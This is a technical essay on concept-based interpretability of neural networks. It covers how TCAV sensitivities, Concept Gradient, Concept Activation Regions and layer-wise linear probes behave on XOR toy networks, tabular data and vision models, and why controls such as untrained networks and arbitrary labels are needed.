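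At the input layer of the random-search network, the sensitivity to x₁ has the right sign at (1, 0), where it is +4.3, and at (0, 1), where it is −6.2. At (1, 1) it is about +0.6, which suggests that switching x₁ off would lower the score, but doing so raises it by 7.1. This point lies near the bottom of a valley in the score, so the slope there is a poor guide to the score on the far side.

### Two controls

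The hidden-layer result for "the bits differ" depends on the output weights as well as on what the hidden layer learned. If we keep the ReLU network's hidden layer but change the output weights from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) and add a constant of 1, the network outputs 1 when the bits match, the opposite of XOR. The hidden vector for "the bits differ" is still (½, ½), but the sensitivity changes from +1 to −1, and the TCAV score on the same two inputs falls from 1 to 0.

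The other control replaces the learned hidden layer with an untrained one. A line cannot separate the XOR classes because the corners satisfy (0, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1) + (1, 0). Four points that satisfy no relation of this kind are affinely independent, meaning that the three arrows from one of them to the others are linearly independent. This requires at least three dimensions. For such points, one can choose w to produce any three differences in score along the arrows and b to set the score of the starting point, so a linear classifier can produce all 16 labellings of the four points, including XOR.

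A wide enough random ReLU layer will almost always make XOR linearly separable. Barring a coincidence in the weights, a unit breaks the relation that prevents separation if its boundary passes between the corners, and with many random units some boundaries will. Units that are active at all four corners, or at none, preserve the relation. Three units can be enough. The weights below are small, untrained whole numbers, and only the final column needs fitting.

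| Input | g₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) | g₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) | g₃ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | 5 − 2g₁ − g₂ − 5g₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mean-difference vector for "the bits differ" is (−½, ½, −½). With the gradient (−2, −1, −5), the sensitivity is 1 − ½ + 2½ = 3 for every input, so the TCAV score is 1. The untrained layer therefore passes the test that looked like the best evidence for learned hidden layers, because XOR requires a hidden layer to be non-linear but doesn't require it to be learned.

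*Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives a tidier construction of the same kind, with one hidden unit for each possible input pattern (four units for two bits, 2ᴺ for N bits). The output weights can select the patterns that should give 1, so the same hidden layer works for any function of the bits, not just XOR.

The sensitivity to "x₁ is on" is also misleading in the three-unit layer, so the problem wasn't only that two inputs landed on one point. This layer keeps all four inputs apart, and x₁ can be read from it exactly as (g₁ + 2g₂ + g₃ − 1)/3. The concept's mean-difference vector is (½, 1½, −½), which gives a sensitivity of −1 − 1½ + 2½ = 0, as before. The classifier-normal vector is worse. It points along (1, 2, 1) and gives a sensitivity of −2 − 2 − 5 = −9 for every input, which would mean that x₁ always lowers the score. Both vectors fail because the linear output makes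 the sensitivity the same for every input, while the effect of x₁ changes sign with x₂.

### A concept that vanishes from one hidden layer

In a deeper network, the choice of hidden layer also matters. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* compared XOR networks with one and two hidden layers on continuous inputs, which the networks had to convert into something like bits and combine. In the network with two hidden layers, the first only converted the inputs, and its pattern of sensitivity to them resembled the pattern in networks trained on the simpler functions AND and OR. The network with one hidden layer had to convert and combine in a single step. A concept such as "the bits differ" may therefore be missing from the first hidden layer of a fully trained network.

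A concept can also become unreadable in a later layer after an earlier layer has made it readable. In 2026 BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, published *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, which uses a network built to show this. A frozen sentence encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer ReLU network uses them to predict eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the text mentions a food or asks a question. After the second layer, which outputs 64 activations, every feature except one has a direction. Entrants had to find the exception, describe its geometry, and train a network with a stranger geometry. More than a hundred people submitted correct answers.

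The feature that was not linearly encoded was easy to find. One solver fitted linear classifiers to the 64 activations and got 97–100% accuracy on seven features but 44.5% on "country", whether the text mentions a country. The network itself predicted this feature with about 96% accuracy, so the activations had to encode it non-linearly, and small non-linear classifiers recovered it. A team repeated the linear test at neighbouring layers and got 99% for country after the first layer, 43% after the second and 96% after the third.

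Solvers described the geometry in ways that sound incompatible. One found a bullseye in one plane of the 64-dimensional space, with sentences that mention a country near the centre and the others further out. The team described an XOR with food, because they could read country with 93% accuracy after multiplying each sentence's position along one axis by +1 if the sentence mentions food and −1 if it doesn't.

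These are largely the same arrangement. Imagine an axis with food sentences on the positive side and the rest on the negative side, and give the four groups made-up positions:

| | No food, no country | No food, country | Food, country | Food, no country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the axis | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Distance from the centre | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Position times food sign | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

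The last two rows are equal because multiplying a number by its own sign gives its absolute value. Mentioning a country moves a sentence up the axis if the sentence doesn't mention food and down if it does, just as x₁ raises or lowers the output of XOR depending on x₂. Both the country sentences and the others average 0, so the mean-difference vector is zero, as it was for "the bits differ" at the input. A third solver's figures support this reading. The most informative axis had a cosine of 0.87 with the food direction, and the four combinations of food and country were almost equally common, with 365 to 386 sentences each. That solver also checked whether the country label was itself an XOR, AND or OR of two other labels and found that it was not, so the XOR is in how the layer encodes country, not in the data.

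The bullseye is a fuller description than the XOR account, which amounts to the same pattern projected onto a single axis. In the original work on the bullseye, a single axis gave 94.7% accuracy and the plane gave 97.3%. Direction around the centre also encodes sentiment.

The solver who found the bullseye then tested whether the network used it. Moving sentences without a country towards the centre, and changing nothing else, flipped the country prediction in 82.1% of cases. Moving country sentences outwards flipped it in 99.2%, while the other seven predictions changed in about 1% of cases. Giving every sentence the same average position in the plane cut country accuracy to 50.1% and lowered accuracy on the other features by at most two percentage points. The solver also examined the gradients of the country output, which can be computed without labels or a fitted classifier. They varied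 almost entirely within two dimensions, and their plane had an overlap score of 0.76 with the bullseye plane, compared with about 0.18 for random planes. The team checked its own account by swapping a single fitted coordinate between sentences, which also flipped the output.

This layer is shaped by two rounds of learned weights, but an analyst who ran TCAV there would get a concept vector made mostly of noise. The analyst might well conclude that the network had no concept of a country, a conclusion that these tests contradict.

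The mechanism was close to that of the small XOR network. Before the ReLU in the second layer, a linear classifier could still predict country, mainly from 53 units whose values were negative for nearly every sentence. The ReLU set these to zero and left only the bullseye. In the next layer, each of the 16 units that mattered most for country became active on one side of a line through the plane. These lines faced outwards in different directions, so the sum of the units' activations approximated the distance from the centre. The XOR network does this with two units facing opposite ways, whose activations sum to |x₁ − x₂|.

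BlueDot built this network for a competition, so it proves that a trained hidden layer can lose a concept direction but is little evidence of how often that happens. The entrants' attempts suggest it takes deliberate effort. The team tried to store sentiment as a ring around the average in two dimensions of the second layer. The ring formed, but a linear classifier on the whole layer could still classify sentiment with 93% accuracy because the other dimensions contained copies. The solver who found the bullseye reduced linear accuracy for country to 64% across a whole layer while the network's predictions stayed 99% accurate, but only by training adversarial classifiers alongside the network to remove the copies.

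## Can a non-linear concept model make the input layer informative?

The input layer gave no vector for "the bits differ" because no straight line separates the corners of the square where the bits differ from those where they match. One can object that this limitation comes from using a linear model rather than from the input layer. Two methods from 2022 use a non-linear model of the concept instead. Only one of them keeps the idea of a sensitivity.

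### A sensitivity for a curved concept

*Concept Gradient* uses a separate function g that predicts how strongly the concept is present. The aim is to find how much the class score f changes per unit change in the concept. With a single input number x, the chain rule gives f′(x)/g′(x), provided g′(x) is not zero. With many inputs, there are infinitely many small steps that raise g by the same amount. To make a picture redder, for example, one can change only the colour, or change the colour and a shape as well. The method takes the shortest such step, which runs along the gradient of g. The resulting change in score per unit of concept is

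CG(x) = ∇f(x) · ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖²

If g is linear, its gradient is the classifier's weight vector everywhere, and the formula gives the ordinary concept sensitivity divided by that vector's length, so the signs and the TCAV score stay the same. If g is non-linear, its gradient can point in different directions for different inputs, as XOR requires.

The ReLU network that computes f = |x₁ − x₂| has gradient (1, −1) at (1, 0). The table shows three concept models that equal 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and equal 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

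| Concept model g | Gradient of g at (1, 0) | Concept gradient at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | (1, −1) | 1 |
| (x₁ − x₂)² | (2, −2) | 0.5 |
| 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 2x₁² − 2x₂² | (−1, 1) | −1 |

The values at (0, 1) are the same. With x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, the raw input therefore gives the result that a linear vector gave only in the hidden layer. The model (x₁ − x₂)² is twice as steep at the corner, which halves the result. The last model reverses the sign because it rises to 1.125 between (0, 0) and (1, 0) and then falls back to 1, so it slopes the wrong way at the corner. Perfect accuracy on the probe set does not determine the size or sign of the result, because both depend on the values g takes between examples. Probe photographs cover almost none of pixel space, and the paper warns that a non-linear g needs enough data to avoid overfitting.

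A non-linear concept model doesn't help with the concept "x₁ is on". The natural choice of g is x₁ itself, which is linear, so the TCAV score at the input is still ½.

The choice of layer can still reverse the result. If the class score depends on the input only through the concept, the concept gradient is the same at every layer. Otherwise it may differ between layers, because the shortest step depends on the scale of the activations. The earlier affine network computes x₁ − 1.5x₂, and its hidden layer multiplies the two inputs by 1 and 3. For the concept x₁ + x₂, the concept gradient is −0.25 at the input and +0.75 in the hidden layer.

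### Which layer worked best for birds

*Concept Gradient* ran a synthetic test on a network trained on a weighted sum of two sine functions, each of a different input, and treated the two sines as the concepts. The concept models were separate networks that shared only the input with the network being explained. The mean squared error of the estimated importance was 0.0036, compared with 0.035 to 0.066 for linear vectors in the first three hidden layers. This test was easy for the input layer because each concept depended on one input and rose steadily with it over the range tested.

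A harder test used about 11,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 labelled attributes such as bill shape and eye colour. The researchers obtained g by copying the species classifier and retraining some of its layers to predict the attributes. They then ranked the attributes for each photograph by importance and measured recall at 30, the share of the photograph's labelled attributes that appeared in the top 30. A random ranking would score about 0.27.

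| Network | Linear vectors, best result | Concept gradient, best result | Concept gradient at the input, same architecture for f and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| ResNet50 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| VGG16 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The best results came from late layers before the final one. The two methods coincide at the final layer, which was the best layer for linear vectors and the worst for the concept gradient. The paper recommends using the latest layer from which g can still predict the concept as well as it can from earlier ones. Earlier layers contain redundant information, so f and g may rely on different parts of it, in which case their gradients don't align.

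Even at the input, the concept gradient outperformed linear vectors at their best layer, but this depended on g processing pixels in much the same way as f. When f and g had different architectures, recall at the input fell to between 0.49 and 0.62. For Inception v3, recall was 0.87 when g started from the weights of f, the species classifier, and 0.58 when it started from general ImageNet weights, although the two versions differed much less in how accurately they predicted attributes (97% and 92%).

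Recall at 30 also treats every attribute in the photograph as important. If a classifier ignored eye colour, a faithful explanation would rank eye colour low and score lower as a result.

### Regions instead of directions

Also in 2022, Crabbé and van der Schaar argued in *Concept Activation Regions* that nothing requires a network to arrange concepts along straight lines. Consider a classifier for tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Its penultimate layer has to make the four classes linearly separable, but it doesn't have to make striped animals linearly separable from unstriped ones. If tigers and zebras occupy opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, "striped" is an XOR, and no straight line separates the two groups.

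Their method replaces the line with a kernel classifier, which classifies a point by its closeness to the probe examples. A common measure of closeness between activations a and a′ is exp(−‖a − a′‖²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance. For the concept "the bits differ" at the raw input, the point (1, 0) has an average closeness of 0.57 to the two concept examples and 0.37 to the other two, so it falls inside the concept's region. At (0, 0) the two averages swap, so that point falls outside.

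The TCAR score for a class is the share of its examples whose activations fall inside the region. TCAR uses no gradient and doesn't depend on anything above the chosen layer, so at the input it depends on none of the network's weights. For the class "XOR gives 1", the TCAR score for "the bits differ" is 1 at the input whether the network is trained, untrained or always outputs 0. The argument against the input layer therefore holds for TCAR, although it doesn't hold for TCAV scores.

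Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and the bird photographs, with 200 examples in each half of the probe set. The kernel classifier detected concepts more accurately than a linear one, and the gap was widest in deep layers. They attribute this to early layers having many more activations, which makes it easier for a linear classifier to separate a few hundred examples. The kernel classifier's accuracy also tended to rise with depth.

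They then compared each score at the penultimate layer with the true proportion of the class that shows the concept. The correlations were as follows:

| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours TCAR by design. TCAR counts how many examples a classifier assigns to the concept, so an accurate classifier reproduces the true proportion even if the network never uses the concept. TCAV estimates the effect on the class score, which need not match that proportion. The results are good evidence only that the penultimate layer encodes these concepts along curved boundaries.

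Later work has not settled which approach explains networks better. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* found that the computation needed for concept regions grows with the square of the number of random examples, while the computation for linear vectors grows in proportion to that number. The study did not rank the methods by quality. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) returned to a single vector, fitted to the arrows between neighbouring examples on either side of the boundary. In one hidden layer of a digit classifier, these vectors raised the target class's score more than classifier-normal vectors did for almost every pair of digits. They would fail on XOR at the input layer, because the four arrows between neighbouring corners cancel out.

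### What a good fit at the input shows

If a person can see stripes in a photograph, the pixels contain enough information to detect them, and a flexible enough g can learn to detect them too. This would be true even if the network under study had never been trained. An accurate g at the input is therefore evidence about the concept and the photographs, not about the network.

Processing can discard information about the input but cannot add any. If g can be arbitrarily flexible, a concept can never be predicted more accurately from a hidden layer than from the input. A drop in accuracy at a later layer can show that the network has discarded the concept, as the small XOR network discards x₁.

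The concept gradient at the input still depends on the network through ∇f, so it can be informative where the accuracy of g is not. But it is harder to interpret than a linear sensitivity. When two concept models give different gradients, the analyst has to work out which model follows the concept correctly near the photograph in question. A test on held-out photographs is not enough to decide this, because it checks only the values of g, not its slopes.

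### Why "striped" has no single direction in pixels

We measure each pixel's brightness relative to mid-grey, so a plain grey picture is all zeros. Sliding a regular pattern of black and white stripes sideways by one stripe's width turns black pixels white and white pixels black, so the picture s becomes −s. The two average to plain grey, so if all positions are equally common, the mean-difference vector between striped and grey pictures is zero.

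A linear classifier fails too. To accept both pictures, it needs w·s + b > 0 and −w·s + b > 0. Adding these inequalities gives b > 0, so it also accepts the plain grey picture. Rotating the stripes adds more patterns that one direction would have to cover.

A non-linear concept model can respond equally to matching stripes wherever they fall in the picture. Let p and q be two smooth striped templates, offset by half a stripe's width. The function g(x) = (p·x)² + (q·x)² keeps the same value as matching stripes slide across the picture. Its gradient points towards a higher-contrast version of the stripes already there, so the direction depends on the photograph. On a plain grey picture, the gradient of g is zero and the concept gradient is undefined, so this model can measure the effect of strengthening stripes but not of adding them. Stripes at other angles need more pairs of templates.

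Some visual concepts have a fixed direction in pixel space. For example, raising every pixel's red value gives a picture a red tint regardless of where its objects are.

### Table columns and other inputs with a meaning

In a table, or in physical measurements such as temperature and pressure, each input number may already stand for something a person can name. For example, the concept vector for one more hour of work per week is a 1 in the "hours" column and 0 elsewhere. The sensitivity is then the partial derivative of the score with respect to hours. The analyst needs no probe set or classifier to find the vector, so it has no fitting error.

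A vector fitted to a column's values can differ from the column's own direction. Suppose an income network's score rises by 0.02 per weekly hour worked and ignores sex, and women in the probe set work 5 fewer hours on average. The sensitivity along the sex column is 0. The mean-difference vector for "female" also includes the −5 hours, so its sensitivity is −0.1. The column direction shows whether the network uses the recorded sex, while the mean-difference vector shows how the score responds to the average difference between the groups. For a yes-or-no column, switching the value and rerunning the network is safer than relying on a slope, but if columns constrain each other, changing one alone may create an impossible row.

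Published work on tabular data has mostly fitted concept vectors in hidden layers. In *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data*, Pendyala and Choi (2022) define concepts as true-or-false conditions on columns, such as "age below 25", and fit vectors in the hidden steps of TabNet, a network designed for tables. One of their datasets is a continuous XOR with a million training rows, in which the class is 1 when the first two columns have opposite signs. They test concept vectors on XOR more fully than stevenbischoff's notebook does, but fit none at the raw input.

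One concept was "column 1 positive and column 2 negative". Its average sensitivity for class 1 was positive in the hidden steps, as it should be. A linear concept vector at the input would probably not have given a positive average. If the network's score is −x₁x₂ and the data are symmetric about zero, the mean-difference vector points along (1, −1), and its sensitivity, x₁ − x₂ before scaling, averages zero over the class. The hidden layer therefore has an advantage for concepts that combine columns.

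For a single irrelevant column, both layers can lead to the conclusion that the network ignores it. "Column 5 positive" is easy to read from the raw table, but Pendyala and Choi found that a linear classifier did no better than guessing at this concept from TabNet's hidden steps, which suggests that the network had dropped the column. At the input, the derivative along column 5 should be close to zero, which would also suggest this.

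On census data, the same study ranked five concepts, including "female" and "has a doctorate", by their effect on the prediction of low income. The order matched the share of low earners in each group. That is reassuring, but one could get the same order from the census data without a network. The researchers also tried filling the probe rows with random values, choosing each column independently. This made the classifiers unreliable on the census data but not on the XOR table, whose columns are independent.

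Even in a table, a concept that is not itself a column needs a fitted model. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (2020) selects patients using simple rules on one or several features, and notes that concepts can include signals that the network's inputs do not directly represent. *TabCBM* instead builds a new network for tables that learns concepts, so it does not explain an existing network.

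*Concept Gradient* includes a medical example with 112 columns of data on 1,700 heart-attack patients. One network predicts death and others predict complications from the same columns. A repeat heart attack (3.47) and chronic heart failure (3.27) scored highest and angina after the attack scored lowest (−1.40), which broadly fits the medical literature. This makes the explanation plausible, but if the network differed from the literature, a faithful explanation would differ too.

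In a similar case, Crabbé and van der Schaar detected five prostate-cancer grades with 90–100% accuracy in the penultimate layer of a network that predicts death, and concluded that it had implicitly identified the grades. But the grade follows from two Gleason scores, which describe the tumour's appearance and were among the network's inputs. Without the same test on the raw inputs, we can't tell how much the network contributed to the accuracy.

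Fixed input directions are especially useful for comparing networks. Pendyala and Choi trained several TabNets on census data with different income gaps between men and women. The difference between the concept scores for "male" and "female" shrank along with the gap in the networks' predictions. But they had to fit new vectors for each network, so a change in score could come from the vector as well as from the gradient. Along a fixed column direction, only the gradient can change. A step along it also has the same units in every network, even if the networks have different architectures and no hidden layer in common.

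## Do concepts become easier to read in deeper layers, and does that show learning?

Many analysts fit concept vectors in deep layers because linear classifiers tend to detect concepts more accurately there. This holds for many concepts and networks, but accuracy can also rise with depth in an untrained network. So high accuracy in a deep layer is evidence of learning only if it exceeds the accuracy obtained from the raw input, from an untrained network, and with arbitrary labels.

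### Depth rearranges information without adding any

The mutual information I(C; A) is the number of bits by which seeing the activations A reduces uncertainty about a concept C. For a concept present in half of all photographs, it ranges from 0 bits, when the activations reveal nothing about the concept, to 1 bit, when they settle whether it is present. As the previous section noted, a layer can discard information about the input X but cannot add any. The formal statement is the data processing inequality:

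I(C; A) ≤ I(C; X)

The network computes its activations from the input, so they cannot contain more information about the concept than the input does. Training does not change this, because the weights are already fixed when the network processes a new photograph.

Data can contain information that is hard to use. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal printout of the image file. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

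The one-pixel example from earlier shows the same gap numerically. The pixel's brightness x is −2 or 2 in striped photographs and −1 or 1 in the others, with all four values equally common.

| Activations | Information about "striped" | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 bit | 75% |
| ReLU(x) | 0.5 bits | 75% |
| ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) | 1 bit | 100% |

The pixel's value x determines whether a photograph is striped, but a single threshold on x gets one of the four values wrong. One ReLU unit turns both negative values into 0, which makes half the photographs ambiguous. Two units keep all the information about the concept, and their sum is |x|, so a threshold of 1.5 on the sum separates the striped photographs from the rest.

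An affine layer cannot raise the best accuracy that a linear classifier can reach. If the layer maps its input x to a = Wx + c, a linear classifier w·a + b on its output equals (Wᵀw)·x + w·c + b, which is a linear classifier on x.

Small probe sets complicate the comparison between layers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so many directions will separate a few hundred training examples by accident. A layer with fewer activations may then give higher held-out accuracy even if the best possible linear classifier is no more accurate there than at the input.

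### The first measurements by layer

Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes at successive points in a trained ResNet-50. The classifiers' error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last block. It rose only once, by one percentage point.

We can infer little about raw pixels from the 99% figure. To keep the classifiers small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole picture, which would leave only the average red, green and blue at the input. The number of averages grew from 256 at the first block to 2,048 at the last, so the later classifiers also had more inputs.

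The result also depends on the labels, which were the network's own classes. Training pushes the last hidden layer to make these classes linearly separable, but it doesn't do this for a concept such as "striped".

Kim and colleagues compared how accurately classifiers detected concepts in held-out pictures at different layers. The classifiers detected colours accurately at every layer, while their accuracy for objects and people increased in higher layers. The researchers took these accuracies as a rough guide to where the network learns each concept. This interpretation is doubtful for colour, because a red tint has a fixed direction in the raw pixels and a network could pass it on without learning anything about it.

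Broad categories can also become readable in earlier layers than narrow ones. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that in ResNet-152, accuracy at separating animals from objects levelled off around layer 124, while accuracy on 300 classes reached its maximum only at the end of the network.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and updates a list of numbers for each patch in a series of layers. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that complex concepts mostly appear in later layers, although they could in principle appear early because every patch can draw on every other from the first layer. They labelled each neuron in four vision transformers with the word that best matched the pictures that activated it most. Colours were the largest category in the first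 layer and had almost vanished by the last, where objects and living things dominated. In one network, 19 neurons in the first layer received the label "green".

These labels describe single neurons, so a linear classifier may still be able to read colour from a combination of neurons in the last layer. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) reports results for concept vectors in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a model that takes both pictures and text. On the image datasets, these vectors most often detected concepts best about 78–90% of the way through the model.

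The results of the largest recent comparison are more mixed. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted nearly 90,000 linear classifiers to 15 vision transformers on 18 datasets, measuring at eight points within each block. For versions with 307 million parameters, the table gives accuracy in per cent at the end of the last block and then at the best point anywhere in the network.

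| Network | CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | DTD (textures) | Quickdraw (line drawings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94.9 → 96.1 | 72.6 → 75.2 | 43.5 → 47.6 |
| DINOv2 | 99.0 → 99.1 | 81.6 → 82.8 | 59.6 → 68.0 |
| DINOv3 | 98.8 → 98.9 | 82.7 → 84.2 | 61.0 → 68.0 |
| AIMv2 | 98.1 → 98.4 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 60.7 → 67.6 |

The gains are upper bounds because the researchers used the test scores to pick the best point. They were larger on datasets that were harder for the networks, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between difficulty and gain. When the researchers corrupted the CIFAR-10 test images more severely, the best point moved to an earlier layer.

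On data very different from the original training pictures, accuracy was highest in the middle of the network, but after fine-tuning on those data, it rose steadily towards the final layers. A steady rise therefore seems to depend on the network having trained for those labels or similar ones.

In 64.8% of the 270 combinations of network and dataset, the best point was inside a block, just after a non-linear function in its feedforward part. That part usually has more activations than the block's output, and having more activations makes linear separation easier by itself. So the advantage doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents the classes more explicitly there.

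A concept can also be hard to read from a deep layer even when the network performs well. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* tested five kinds of network at the last hidden layer. All five classified faults accurately on one group of recordings, but linear classifiers could clearly separate the vibration concepts only in DenseNet and ResNet.

### Details that later layers discard

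Readability can also fall with depth. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) measured both a rise and a fall in readability in ViT-B/16, a 12-block vision transformer trained only to classify pictures. One linear model predicted whether an object's outline crossed a patch of the picture, and another predicted the patch's distance from the camera. Sanghavi also fitted both linear models to a copy of the network with random weights.

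| Layer | Outlines, trained | Outlines, untrained | Distance error, trained | Distance error, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.13 m | 1.20 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.88 m | 1.11 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.88 m | 1.12 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.99 m | 1.09 m |

The outline scores are average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of patches and about 0.34 for a random one. Layer 0 here is the list of patches after the network applies a first set of weights, not the raw pixels.

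Sanghavi concludes that outlines become readable before distance, with outlines peaking at layer 5 and distance at layer 8. The peaks are weak evidence, since the distance error is the same at both layers to the nearest millimetre. Layer 3 is better evidence, because the outline score had already reached 0.817 there, while the distance error had fallen only to 1.08 m.

By the last layer, the outline score had lost more than half of its gain since layer 0. Sanghavi attributes this to the final block specialising in telling classes apart, for which the exact position of an outline matters little. A network with a different training task may keep such details. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) tested DINOv3-Large, which learns from unlabelled pictures, on 100 photographs from the indoor dataset that Sanghavi used for distance. Linear predictions of distance improved steadily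 with layer depth. However, each photograph had its own regression with 1,024 predictors, and that large number may account for some of the fit.

Networks can fail to suppress irrelevant details completely. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) studied networks whose task was to identify the direction of a target surrounded by flankers, which are distracting items. A classifier for the target's direction worked across displays that differed in irrelevant ways, which suggests that deeper layers progressively suppress those differences. Yet when the flankers pointed in a different direction from the target and the network made a mistake, its answer was nearly always the flankers' direction.

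Training can also make early layers less readable. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) tracked linear classifiers in EffVit, another vision transformer, during training. Their accuracy on the true classes first rose at every depth, then fell in the early layers while continuing to rise in the later ones.

A linear classifier's accuracy can drop even when the information is still there. The network may have kept the concept in a curved form that only a non-linear classifier would detect, as the BlueDot network did with countries.

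### Comparison with the raw input

An analyst can test whether a layer makes a concept easier to read by fitting the same kind of classifier to the raw input, using the same photographs. If held-out accuracy is clearly higher in the hidden layer, that supports the claim. If the accuracies are equal, the layer has only preserved a concept that was already easy to read, as could be true of the prostate-cancer grades in the previous section.

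In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio's classifier already had an error of about 8%, or about 92% accuracy, on the raw input. A classifier that reaches 98% on a hidden layer should therefore be compared with that 92%, not with the 10% that guessing would give.

The number of inputs to the classifier should also be similar across layers, but this is difficult to arrange. For the Inception v3 network, Alain and Bengio gave each classifier 1,000 randomly chosen activations. Some layers had about 4,000 activations and others as many as 426,320, so the sample covered about a quarter of some layers and about 0.2% of the largest. They acknowledged that no simple choice was fair.

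### Comparison with an untrained network

If a concept can be read more accurately from a layer than from the raw input, the layer's processing helped, but random weights can help too. In the untrained digit network, the error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. This is the same random-layer effect seen with XOR, but on real images.

A fair control is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights, measured at the same layer. If the concept can be predicted more accurately from the trained network, that supports the claim that training made the concept easier to read, while equal accuracy undermines it. Averaging over several untrained networks is safer because results can vary with the random weights.

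In Sanghavi's outline test, the untrained network's score rose by 0.205 between layers 0 and 3, more than half the trained network's rise of 0.361. The trained network scored 0.06 higher than the untrained one at layer 0, 0.23 higher at layer 5 and only 0.02 higher at layer 12, so testing only the last layer would have shown almost no benefit from training. Sanghavi suggests that the untrained network did fairly well on distance because it receives each patch's position, and the floor at the bottom of an indoor photograph is usually close to the camera.

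The depth at which training makes a difference also varies between networks. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compared several vision models with an untrained transformer, using the similarity of word representations instead of linear classifiers. In DINOv3-Large, nouns clustered more than in the untrained network, but mainly at the final layer. In larger DINOv3 models, the clustering increased from the middle layers onwards. Some other models stayed close to the untrained network at every layer.

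Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran the control on artificial pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. Linear classifiers identified colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image classifier. In another set of pictures, small copies of one letter formed a larger letter. Classifiers identified both the large and the small letter from the same untrained layer with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

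Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify one property at a time. Training made that property easier to read, unless it could already be read with perfect accuracy. The other properties became harder to read, though accuracy stayed above chance, and in AlexNet they were least readable in the deepest layers. Accuracy below the untrained baseline is therefore also a sign of learning, in this case learning to do the task without the concept.

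Training can make a concept less readable even when that concept predicts the answer. When shape and colour each gave the correct class every time, AlexNet relied more on colour, and shape was less readable in two of the three tested layers than before training.

Another experiment, by Hermann and Lampinen, helps to show when readability is good evidence of learning. They trained small networks on 32-bit strings in which half the bits contained an easy, linear feature and the other half a hard one that required an XOR computation. The hard feature matched the correct answer 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy one even when it matched only 80% of the time. A linear classifier could read the easy feature fairly well from the last hidden layer even when that feature was useless for the task, but it could read the hard feature reliably only when separate tests showed that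 the network relied on it.

High accuracy is most convincing as evidence of learning when linear classifiers cannot detect the concept in the input or in an untrained network. Concepts that combine several features may well meet this condition, but colour seldom does.

### Arbitrary labels

A classifier can also succeed by memorising. For example, if a language model's activations identify the current input word, a classifier trained to detect nouns can learn a list of them, even if the layer contains no more general information about nouns.

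In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for whether a classifier's accuracy could come from memorisation. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so a classifier could predict the tags only by recognising individual words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. High selectivity supports the claim that the layer encodes the property, while low selectivity means that memorisation could explain the result.

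The test compared two layers of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with an untrained layer placed on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The figures are percentages for a linear classifier.

| | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Accuracy on the real tags is higher in the first layer, but selectivity is higher in the second. Accuracy on arbitrary tags is much lower in the second layer than in the untrained one, which suggests that the classifier relied less on recognising words there and more on something the layer had learned from context. The real tags alone would suggest that training had added almost nothing, because the second layer beats the untrained one on them by only 0.3 points.

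The danger is greater with flexible classifiers. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. This control is therefore more important for the non-linear concept models in the previous section than for linear vectors.

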